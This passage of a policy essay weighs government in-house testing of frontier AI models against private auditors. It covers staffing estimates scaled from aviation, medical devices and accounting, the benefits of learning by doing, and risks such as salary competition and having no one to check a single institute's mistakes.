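A government could instead hire enough people to do the testing itself. This is more realistic for frontier AI than for medical devices because there are so few products. Based on the figures above, 100 testers could assess all 24 releases in depth. Britain's AI Security Institute already has more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year, though it also does research and other work.

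Stein and colleagues also arrive at hundreds of staff, using a different method. They took the number of people who oversee audits in other American industries and scaled it to the size of the country's generative AI industry, $25 billion in 2024. This gives 600 to 900 people when scaled from aviation, 100 to 200 from medical devices, and fewer than 30 from accounting. They call these estimates rough, and one weakness of the method is that an industry's revenue can grow tenfold while the number of models that need testing hardly changes.

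The stronger argument for in-house testing is that people learn by doing it. Stein and colleagues found that in aviation, nuclear cybersecurity and several other fields, public bodies learned from continued access to companies' information. This helped them write standard guidelines, and over time private auditors could take on work the public bodies had done. If frontier AI follows the same course, governments should do more of the testing now, while the methods are unsettled, and borrow more expertise later. Even then, they would have to keep enough of their own testers to avoid the FAA's mistake with the 737 MAX.

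Government staff can also see classified information about weapons, and they don't depend on clients for business. But developers can offer them far higher salaries, and if one institute does every test, nobody else can catch its mistakes, which could affect every company's models at once. Its own government can also disrupt its work. In 2026, non-profit assessors could carry on while the American testing centre was in turmoil. Without a legal right of access, even 100 excellent testers can examine only the models that developers choose to show them.
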